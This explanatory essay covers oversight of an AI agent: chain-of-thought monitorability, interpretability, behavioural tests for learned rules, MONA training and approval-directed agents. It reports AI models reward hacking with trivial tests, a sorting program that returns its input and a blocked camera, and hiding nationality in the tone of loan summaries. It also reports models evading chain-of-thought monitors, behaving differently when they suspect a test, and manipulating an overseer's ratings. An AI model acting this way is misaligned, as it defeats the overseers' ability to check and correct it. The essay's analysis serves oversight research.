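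Their objection weakens the claim that the reasoning has no effect on the decision. If old complaints lead Arthur to search an update for faults, and Arthur then lists real ones, the list did produce the decision. But Hugh still doesn't know that Arthur searches less hard when nobody has complained.

Chance also affects the rates. Suppose a model changes its answer in 6% of reruns without a hint, and those changes are spread evenly over three other options. About 2% of reruns then land on the hinted option by luck. If 20% of the hinted runs switch to that option, about a tenth of the switches researchers count have nothing to do with the hint, and reasoning that omits the hint is accurate in those cases.

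### How much a monitor can learn from the reasoning

An overseer may not need a complete account of Arthur's reasoning if he can detect the few things that worry him. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out, even if everything the second model writes is accurate.

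*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, July 2025) called this kind of monitoring a promising but imperfect safety method and warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's results for Astra support the warning. The company's *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026 stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI measures this by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first one did. In some tests the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. In others the monitor has to work out which steps the first model took to solve a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor flags with the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor can't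 do well by flagging everything.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed where both models wrote at length, but monitors still did worse on Astra in two tests. In these, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers overall, while its reasoning seemed to make an independent case for each answer. One of the two tests used health questions involving a patient's opinion. Astra's final answers to those questions mentioned the planted influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that ignored the reasoning did better on Astra. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way past the restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

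Nobody had asked the model to hide anything in these tests. OpenAI says its concerns about Astra evading monitors come largely from other tests, in which it told the model to evade them. It also says Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. A model can behave better on average while its overseers find it harder to tell why.

The written reasoning is becoming less informative, perhaps because models can do more without it. AISI estimated how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, measured by how long the problem takes a person. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. An Arthur built on a model like Astra could do calculations that would take a person half an hour without writing any reasoning for Hugh to read.

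Astra can also change what it writes in its reasoning when instructed to, an ability OpenAI calls controllability. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described tests in which models were given instructions such as to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the chain of thought. Most of the models complied less than 10% of the time. By September, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought of roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described a sunlit desk and a mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer.

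OpenAI doesn't yet know why controllability rose so sharply. It found that controllability grew during reinforcement learning, whereas the study behind the March figures had found that a common form of it reduced controllability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that better basic training and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. The next release fits that forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better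 in some tests.

In guidelines of 29 September 2026, which The Indian Express describes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI said that the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning should not see its step-by-step reasoning. Rewarding good-looking reasoning can teach a model to produce it without changing its behaviour. Graders did accidentally see the reasoning in some training of recent models. Redwood Research reviewed the incident and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which gave reasons to think that monitorability had not suffered. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted on Astra, so hiding reasoning from graders isn't enough to keep it readable.

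Training might also restore some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output, without using a monitor to score it. They tried this on three models whose reasoning researchers had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But a chain of thought can be informative about an output without giving the real reason for it. "The tests look fine, so I will install it" predicts an installation very well, even if Arthur decided to install it because nobody had complained.

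Giving a monitor more text can even make it worse at finding violations. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation, and that other experiments have found cases where the reasoning exposed problems the actions didn't. AISI pointed to the risk that models from the same family miss the same problems. So Hugh can't assume that adding Arthur's reasoning to the record will help whoever checks it.

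### Looking inside the network

If written reasoning is unreliable, Hugh could try to judge the computation itself. Demski accepts that people can't realistically give process-level feedback without powerful transparency tools, which show how a network reaches its answers. Even with such tools, people could label only fairly simple examples of good and bad reasoning, and the system would have to generalize correctly from these to computations that nobody understands.

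A commenter on his work thought transparency was the main technical difficulty. In people, at least, thoughts about servers, thoughts about how to think about servers, and thoughts about those thoughts seem to be mixed together. They take the same form and use the same learned machinery. If Arthur is like this, Hugh won't find Arthur's method stored separately from the rest of Arthur's thinking.

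Demski replied that whole-process feedback doesn't require sorting the levels. Hugh therefore doesn't need a clear account of how Arthur's mind is organised, but he still has to recognise bad computation, and Demski didn't claim to have the tools for that.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a goal closer to Hugh's problem. It wants to tell whether a model's output looks good "for the right reasons". To do this, it would work out why a model normally does well, then flag any case where the model does well through some other mechanism. If Arthur's low estimates normally come from test results, such a detector would raise an alarm when tonight's 0.8% came from the complaint record. But Hugh could not assume that Arthur's usual mechanism is the right one, because Arthur may have relied on complaints from the start.

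In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. ARC is working first on ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its internal numbers without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what people have seen.

The researcher illustrates the difference with the problem of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose you check 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's approach starts from an argument that even and odd counts should be equally common, and that knowing the result for one number doesn't help predict the result for another. The sample therefore changes the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which moves the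 overall estimate from 50% to about 50.000002%. If the argument is wrong, the estimate may be very poor, and someone has to find the structure the argument left out.

The corresponding rule for Arthur is never to conclude from 100 good updates that the next 10,000 will be good. ARC has a method that beats sampling on average for a simple kind of network with randomly chosen internal numbers. Arthur's numbers come from training, which builds in structure, and the researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. ARC also expects to have to watch a network during training, because the finished network might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and the same might be true of a finished network.

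Simpler tools that read a network's internal activity already exist. OpenAI is investigating them as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, and Bakker and Anwar found that small detectors predicted unsafe responses better after their training. Hugh can use a detector to learn that something he has thought to look for is probably present, but he would need much more than that to establish that Arthur follows the 1% rule.

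### Which rule did Arthur learn?

Suppose the stated rule is to install updates with under a 1% chance of failure, but the network has learned to install updates that past reviewers did not complain about. This could easily happen if Arthur's training used old reviews to mark which updates had gone well, because the two rules would have given nearly the same answers during training.

Suppose engineers establish the true risk of last year's 5,000 updates by testing each one repeatedly on spare machines. They find 4,850 low-risk updates that drew no complaints and 50 risky ones that did. The rules agree on these 4,900 updates but disagree on 60 harmless ones that annoyed people, perhaps by changing the login screen, and 40 risky ones that drew no complaints because no reviewer used the affected servers.

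Hugh might first count failures. If low-risk updates fail 0.2% of the time and risky ones 10%, the stated rule leads to about 10 failures a year and the learned rule to about 14. Both are far below 1% of installations, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance. Checking a random sample of updates is little better. The rules give different results for only 2% of updates, so a sample of 20 has a 67% chance of including none of those. Hugh would need to check 149 to have a 95% chance of including even one, and he would notice a problem only if he then established that update's true risk.

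He learns much more by choosing or altering the cases himself.

| Test | Arthur follows the 1% rule | Arthur avoids complaints | Separates the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a year's failures | About 10 | About 14 | No |
| Ask Arthur which rule it uses | "Under 1%" | Probably "under 1%" | No |
| Offer an update that failed 10 of 100 trials and resembles nothing people complained about | Refuses | Installs | Yes |
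| Offer a well-tested update that changes the login screen | Installs | Refuses | Yes |
| Add complaints about spelling in the vendor's notes | Estimate stays the same | Estimate rises | Yes |
| Replace good trial results with bad ones and leave the complaints alone | Estimate rises | Estimate stays the same | Yes |

The complaints Hugh adds have to be irrelevant to failure. If he adds reports of crashes, even an Arthur that follows the stated rule should raise its estimate, since crashes are evidence of risk. Hugh should also repeat each test, because Arthur's estimates may vary from run to run. If both the trial results and the spelling complaints change the estimate, Arthur has learned a mixture of the rules, and the size of each change shows roughly how much weight Arthur gives each factor.

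Reading the chain of thought can reveal that Arthur isn't following the stated rule, but it can't confirm that Arthur is. If Arthur writes that it refused an update because people disliked the last one, Hugh has good evidence that it isn't following the rule. If Arthur writes only about test results, Hugh should still run the tests in the table. With a tool that reads internal activity, researchers could also suppress whatever represents complaints and see whether the estimate changes. They would first have to find the right pattern and make sure that it represents nothing else.

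All of these tests assume that Arthur treats Hugh's planted cases like real ones. Exame reports that, in OpenAI's checks of six models, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding-agent sessions OpenAI examined. If Arthur follows the stated rule only when it suspects a test, it will pass every test in the table. Hugh can make this less likely by altering the records of real updates in the ordinary queue and stopping the installation at the last moment.

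Hugh also has to think of a rival rule before he can test for it. The complaint rule is easy to test once someone has suggested it, because he can work out where it differs from the 1% rule. But a network that follows the 1% rule except when an update arrives during a change of payroll supplier would give the right answer in every row, and Hugh would have no reason to test an update that arrives during such a change.

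## What happens when an AI is trained on approval of each step?

After Arthur is trained, Hugh can test only for the wrong rules he thinks of. The company might do better to influence which rule Arthur learns, mainly through what it rewards during training.

Suppose Arthur practises on the weekend job of updating forty servers. The company could reward Arthur on Monday for the number of servers that work. This takes little of Hugh's time, but it rewards Arthur equally for being careful or lucky, and it also rewards anything that makes broken servers look healthy. Alternatively, Hugh could rate each step when Arthur proposes it. This takes far more of Hugh's time and limits Arthur to steps whose purpose Hugh can see. The company could also combine the two methods.

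Researchers first compared these options on mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that rewarding only the final answer led to about as many correct answers as feedback on the steps, but left more errors in the working. On harder problems, *Let's verify step by step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that a model trained to judge each step picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained to judge only final answers. Mathematics suits this kind of supervision because a line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes after it, but a step in server maintenance can be reasonable on its own and still prepare for something Hugh would never accept.

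Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that approving each step often won't make an AI safer. Developers who reward individual steps usually also let later rewards count towards earlier steps, so the AI learns steps that look good to the overseer and lead to a high final score. If the score is flawed, the AI can learn to exploit it while every step still looks good to the overseer.

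### Removing the later rewards

An AI is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call the hack multi-step when it needs at least two steps and no single step would be enough. For example, an early step may corrupt the measurements the overseer uses to judge later steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations because it counts all later rewards. In situation sᵢ, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

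r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ)],

where r is the reward for a step, the sum runs over every later step j until the task ends, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method from Google DeepMind that maximizes only

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The reward for each step has two terms. The first is the step's immediate reward, which is often zero. The second, called non-myopic approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made before he sees the outcome. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training rewards it for looking ahead only where the overseer has looked ahead too.

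Suppose Arthur has to prepare a server and then install an update, and the company scores the installation by how few faults the monitoring system reports. To prepare, Arthur can either back up the settings or make the monitoring system less sensitive. Hugh sees why a backup is useful. He doesn't suspect a trick in the other option, but he rates it lower because he can't see why an update would need it.

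| First step | Hugh's approval | Later reward for the installation | Total in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the settings | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Make the monitoring less sensitive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training favours the less sensitive monitoring when γ is 1, and would for any γ above 0.5, although the server has just as many faults as before. MONA compares only 0.6 with 0.4, so it favours the backup. Arthur still gets a reward for the installation when it reaches that step, but the reward no longer counts in favour of its earlier actions. This works even if Hugh doesn't recognise the exploit, as long as he likes it less than the honest alternative.

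Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version by tracing what an action can affect. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current situation and the current step's reward and approval. Because the incentive still covers approval, Arthur gains if Hugh overrates the step. If Arthur describes the monitoring system as prone to false alarms, and Hugh raises his rating from 0.4 to 0.7, MONA will also train Arthur to make the system less sensitive.

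MONA also does not prevent a bad step that earns its whole reward at once. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they expect overseers to detect and fix single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. MONA gives Hugh very little protection if "update all forty servers" counts as one step.

### Tests, loans and a camera

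The researchers tested MONA in three small environments. In each, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The first environment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. The model wrote ten test cases, and a fixed copy of the model rated whether they were valid and correct. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. The copy wasn't told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the model could write correct tests that a useless program would pass.

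After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinarily trained model was doing this regularly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the model's own tests, while MONA scored higher on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this affected what the model tried during training.

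The second environment was about loans. The same language model summarized an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers generated the applications so that nationality gave the right answer every time: accept if Welsh, reject if English. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

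0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

A monitor also penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. It wrote that an English applicant with the same finances had very little disposable income left. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 both before and after the switch.

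The monitor gave both models average penalties below 0.002 out of 1, so an overseer who relied on approval of the summaries would have accepted both methods, including the one that used nationality. The decision scores revealed the difference only because the researchers had generated the data and knew that no model could average more than 0.4 without using nationality. Switching the nationalities then confirmed it.

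The monitor's ratings also seem to have had little effect on what the models learned. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned more reward, but the ordinarily trained model still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The difference between the two methods came from whether the reward for the decision also counted in favour of the summary.

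The third environment was a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode would end when the camera detected it. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 per move, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. To set the approval, the researchers calculated the score that an agent behaving as intended would get from each position.

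*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates of cheating and of doing the intended task, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released for their neural-network version. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. After MONA training, it cheated in none and did the intended task in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating. This matters because an agent that had never found the exploit would also not cheat, but this agent already knew the exploit.

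Another environment produced no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to coordinate but never settled on one, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. The favourable results therefore come from environments where multi-step hacking was easy to produce, and they give little evidence of how often it would arise elsewhere.

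### When Hugh waits for the result

Hugh might want a firmer basis for his approval than a guess about the future. He could let a fixed copy of Arthur finish the job on a test machine and then rate Arthur's first step by the score the copy achieved. In the server example, the backup would then get 0.5 and the less sensitive monitoring 0.9, so MONA would train Arthur to choose the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan experiment. They rated each summary by the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model in training could no longer coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions, but it soon learned to put nationality into the tone again, because the frozen copy responded to tone.

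They rank several ways to construct approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for Hugh to ask whether a step would help him finish the job himself. This limits Arthur to plans that Hugh could complete, so they usually prefer that Hugh ask whether the step would help if Arthur carried on. Hugh could also consult a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. But traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would raise the approval and lead Hugh to reward the trick without knowing about it. If Hugh waits for the real outcome and uses it to reward the step, he is using ordinary training.

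The exploit can return even if Hugh has perfect foresight, if he bases his approval on the measured reward he predicts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the policy with the highest measured reward when approval exactly equals the reward that the best policy would go on to collect. They present this as evidence that an agent trained with MONA can be highly capable. But in the server example, the policy with the highest measured reward tampers with the monitoring. Hugh therefore has to predict how well the server will run instead.

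### How much the overseer contributes

On his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) questioned David Lindner, one of the paper's lead contributors, about the programming tests. If the rating measures only correctness, ten copies of a trivial but correct test get the same rating as a thorough set, and MONA gives the model no reason to prefer either. Similarly, if Hugh gave both of Arthur's preparations 0.6, Arthur's choice would depend on its habits before training.

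Lindner replied that the model would probably not start with trivial tests, and that nothing in MONA would push it towards them. But he thought the rating model slightly preferred thorough tests, despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason the trick didn't appear under MONA. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He defended the rating model as a fair stand-in for a person who can't evaluate tests properly but finds ten identical tests odd.

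That defence is reasonable, and the same rater did not stop the hacking under ordinary training. But the defence implies that MONA relies on the overseer having at least a vague preference for honest steps. Hugh could probably manage that for the monitoring system, but he might not if Arthur's set-up step were as dull and familiar as any other change of settings.

Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had made in 2020. An overseer who rates a step by the future it will lead to has to imagine that future, and may get it wrong. In Filan's telling, an AI is writing a book, and a person gives the first paragraph a high rating because he expects the book to sell well, not realising that it will be propaganda in favour of AI. Training on that rating encourages the AI to plan for a future that looks good as the reader imagines it. MONA limits Arthur to plans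 whose value Hugh thinks he can see, but Hugh may still be wrong about where they lead.

In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues found that an agent trained with noisy approval needed to count rewards further ahead to do the task well, which made cheating more likely. An agent trained with no approval at all needed to count rewards further ahead to learn the task, but it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval.

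Heath then replaced the calculated approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a company would have. One simple classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another predicted whether it belonged to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes.

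Heath warns against reading the zero as a success. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations ran only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. With longer training, it might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers. The experiment does not show whether MONA's protection holds when the overseer is a trained model, which Arthur would need if Hugh couldn't rate every step himself.

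### The price of staying understandable

MONA discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised its brilliance only afterwards. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have marked it down. In Go, marking down such moves would only weaken play, because the rules define winning exactly. Doing so makes more sense where the score is unreliable, since a baffling plan with a high score may then be either brilliant or a hack.

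The agent can do more than imitate people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's agent scores at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do from the next situation onwards. The agent can consider more options than the expert at each step, though it relies on the expert's idea of what comes next. In early 2025 they nevertheless advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, but to watch for reward hacking and correct it. They developed MONA for systems whose hacks people might be unable to detect.

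Developers can also choose a setting in between, where the agent counts rewards for the next M steps and approval covers everything after that. A larger M usually makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunity to hack its reward. In the camera environment, the agent could safely look further ahead when it needed more boxes to block the camera. Hugh can't use this result to choose M for Arthur, because he doesn't know how many steps an unforeseen exploit would take.

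An agent with a shorter horizon does not always score lower. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. The first agent does better only because the option that looks best immediately also happens to be best in the long run. Similarly, an agent trained with MONA could take the first step of a hack because Hugh happened to like that step. Arthur might also have aims that its training never rewarded, and MONA does not guarantee that Arthur won't plan for those.

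### Approving the inside during training

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses a scheme that would train an AI on approval of both its answers and its internal workings. In this form of iterated amplification, each new version of the AI learns to give answers that a person helped by the current version would approve of, instead of copying the answers the two produce together. The assisted person also examines the new version's internals with transparency tools and estimates the chance that it would do something catastrophic, and training pushes that estimate down.

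The person Arthur assists could check one fairly simple property, which is whether Arthur picks each action for the approval it will get rather than for its later consequences. MONA removes the reward for pursuing later consequences, and this kind of check would test whether the network really ignores them. Hubinger notes that developers could use such a check to produce Christiano's approval-directed agents.

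Hubinger sees a benefit in checking an AI throughout training, because this can steer it away from deception before the deception starts. But an AI that trains against a check may learn to pass it without having the property it tests for. Approval could make this worse because it directly rewards fooling the overseer, and if the overseer also judges the AI's internals, the AI has a reason to obscure them. On the other hand, an AI trained to be useful to the overseer might give better advice, which would make the overseer a better inspector. Hubinger argues for these effects but gives no experiment showing which is larger.

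Hubinger also considers a related scheme, based on imitation, in which the AI is inspected at intervals but not trained on the results. Training then doesn't directly push the AI to pass the inspection, but the AI may have become deceptive since the last inspection and learned to hide it. A company could use both kinds of check on Arthur, as long as it kept some of the checks out of training. The switched nationalities in the loan experiment were informative partly because neither model had been trained on them.

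## Could an AI persuade its overseer to approve both levels?

In the loan experiment, the model got its summaries past the monitor by adjusting their tone, without changing the monitor's standards. Arthur's daily explanations could also change Hugh's standards, since they may alter what he wants as well as what he believes.

### An argument that would convert Hugh

In 2014 a commenter on Christiano's essay asked him to imagine an argument that would give Hugh alien values if he read it, and would also make him rate Arthur highly. Since Hugh gives the next rating, the commenter expected Arthur to show Hugh the argument.

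Christiano had claimed on Arbital that Arthur would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments", even if it learned what Hugh approves of purely from examples. In that version of the design, Hugh can rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur takes the action it predicts Hugh would rate highest. The commenter thought this made Arthur much like a reward maximizer that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent would still seize the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings if it could do so in a single action.

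Christiano replied that Arthur's choice can affect a rating both by settling which action the rating applies to and by changing Hugh. A reward maximizer takes both effects into account, but Arthur ignores the second. Suppose Hugh would normally rate action X 0.5 and action Y 0.6, but X puts him in such a good mood that he adds 0.2 to every rating. A reward maximizer expects 0.7 from X and 0.6 from Y, so it takes X. Arthur takes Y, because Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X in either mood.

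The converting argument is a harder case because it reverses Hugh's preferences. Christiano gave Arthur two options: NULL, which leaves Hugh alone, and HACK, which shows him the argument. That makes four ratings, and we can give each a number.

| Who rates | NULL | HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after reading the argument | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A reward maximizer chooses the action that gets the highest rating it would actually receive. Hugh would give it 0.8 if it left him alone and 0.9 after the argument converted him, so it shows him the argument.

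Arthur doesn't know which Hugh will do the rating, so it weights the two by p, the probability it assigns to its own choice of HACK. The expected ratings are

NULL: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p

HACK: 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.1 + 0.8p,

and HACK wins only if p is above 0.5. (Christiano's comment seems to attach the two weights to the wrong Hughs, but his conclusion, that Arthur hacks only if it considers this likely enough, requires them this way round.)

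Because p is a belief about what Arthur itself will do, it can be self-fulfilling. If Arthur starts with p at 10%, it expects 0.74 for NULL and 0.18 for HACK, so it leaves Hugh alone. If it starts with p at 90%, it expects 0.26 for NULL and 0.82 for HACK, so it shows him the argument. Christiano thought lower-level parts of the agent would settle which belief it holds. The rule therefore removes the automatic incentive to convert Hugh, but Arthur could still convert him.

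Hugh can raise the threshold by disapproving of HACK more strongly. If he rates it at −1,000, as he did with the collapsing bridge, Arthur hacks only if p is above 99.9%. But a converted Hugh could rate NULL at −1,000, which would lower the threshold back to about 50%.

Christiano did not consider this weighting a major protection, and relied more on two others. One is to keep Arthur's actions too small to contain a whole attack, which is harder to guarantee when the action is a piece of writing. In an exchange preserved in *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*, Daniel Dewey discussed whether a single page of text could corrupt an overseer within an hour. He guessed that it could not, as long as the world contained no other really powerful reasoners, since they could write such a page. He wanted a much better answer than a guess. Wei Dai replied that Christiano usually assumes competition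 with other AIs of comparable resources, and that the argument would probably be trickier than Dewey suggested even without them. Dewey's condition may also fail in Hugh's case, because Arthur could itself be such a reasoner.

The other protection is to have Hugh rate an action as if Arthur had only asked about it and not taken it, a definition Christiano also uses for bootstrapping. The converted Hugh then never rates anything, so the bottom row of the table disappears and Arthur compares 0.8 with 0.1 whatever the value of p. This is the better answer to the commenter, but it depends on how Arthur describes the action. If Hugh has to read the argument before he can rate "show Hugh the argument", the question converts him just as the action would. Another commenter imagined a perfect simulation of Hugh that receives a detailed description of every possible action and turns a dial to show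 its approval. He expected the search to find a sequence that brainwashes the simulation. Hugh could ask for a summary instead, such as "an argument that will probably reverse your view of payroll security within an hour", but Arthur would have to write it, because only Arthur knows what the argument would do.

With these protections in place, Christiano considered outsiders the main remaining danger. Suppose Arthur expects a thief to get into the ratings terminal next week and give the highest rating to leaving it unlocked. Under some versions of the design, those future ratings already affect Arthur's choice, so Arthur leaves the terminal unlocked and the thief gets in. On Arbital, Christiano calls this the most pathological case, because Arthur's changed behaviour may be what gave the outsider the chance to enter ratings.

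### The hard problem of wireheading

An agent is wireheading when it secures its reward signal directly instead of doing what the reward was for. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) divides the problem into an easy and a hard version.

The easy version of the problem is when a program does the scoring. Suppose the company scores Arthur with a program that counts working servers. If Arthur predicts the program's output and tries to raise it, the best plan may be to edit the program so that it always reports forty. The company can prevent this by having Arthur score its plans with today's version of the program. Even if a plan includes editing the program, today's version would count only the servers that would work, so the edit wouldn't raise the plan's score. Demski calls an agent built this way an observation-utility agent.

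In the hard version, the judge is a person, Hugh. Nobody can write down what he wants as a program, so Arthur has to learn it from him, and Hugh can be influenced. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on aiming an AI at human values, treats manipulation as a separate problem that could remain even if the AI were good at learning and shared people's concepts. If the AI must maximize people's values while still uncertain what they are, it may gain by making those values easier to satisfy.

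*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) traces this to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to steer the process. Suppose Arthur is unsure whether Hugh cares more about speed or caution, and finds speed easier to deliver. Arthur can do well by finding out which Hugh prefers, but it may do even better by persuading Hugh to care about speed. Armstrong writes that the problem has a full solution for agents that spread probability over several possible sets of values, but adds that requiring such agents may restrict designers too much.

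Demski is wary of fixing such incentives one at a time. Developers can penalize each known kind of manipulation, but they would have to list every kind in advance, and the list would stay fixed as the AI got smarter. In the easy version, a single design change made all those penalties unnecessary. He sees approval-direction as an attempt at the same kind of change, with a person in place of the program. Hugh judges a plan to influence him before the AI carries it out, so he will usually reject a plan to brainwash him, even if he would be pleased afterwards.

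Demski named two difficulties with this answer: whether a model trained to rate plans in Hugh's place can be trusted to rate them as he would, and how such an agent could compete with agents that plan ahead. Byrnes returned to both in March 2026, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*.

An example from Demski suggests how that could happen. Developers show a system many cases of bridge-building, each labelled by a person, to teach it what building a bridge means. The system might instead learn "whatever people labelled as building a bridge", which fits the examples at least as well. More examples can't separate the two ideas, because nobody can label the same case as both a bridge and not a bridge. Likewise, a stand-in for Hugh might learn "Hugh approves" or "a high rating appears in Hugh's record", and no real entry in the record can be used to tell them apart. Demski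 suggests asking people to classify imaginary cases as well. Hugh could say how he would feel about a bad update that an intruder had rated highly. He could judge only cases he understands, so Arthur would have to explain its ideas in human terms, which Demski considers a large problem in itself.

Byrnes emphasises a different aspect of the second difficulty, which is that Arthur's thinking takes in Hugh's ignorance along with his judgement. He imagines an AI inventing new nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The stand-in can't judge the plan because the person it imitates doesn't know what the phrase means. In the server example, Arthur may discover a pattern of failures that Hugh has no concept for. Arthur could drop the idea, but then the company would lose the benefit. It could instead teach Hugh the concept first,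 but that would change the judge before he gives his verdict, and from outside this may look much like persuasion.

### Pride as an existence proof

Byrnes thinks human pride shows that the present-overseer idea can work in a highly intelligent mind. A man might be proud of his honesty because a woman he greatly admires values honesty. He would love her approval, but he usually wouldn't trick her into believing he was honest to get it. She would be pleased with him if the trick worked, but while he is considering it, he imagines her reaction to the plan itself, and she is appalled.

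Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, a hypothesized part of the brain's inborn reward system that makes people feel good when they see themselves as the kind of person their idols would want them to be. He admits that it's only one motive among many, and the man may go ahead with the trick if other motives outweigh it. It also depends on the man's beliefs about what his idol values, and those beliefs may be wrong. Byrnes offers no method for building the same motive into an AI, and says he doesn't know whether the analogy helps with either difficulty.

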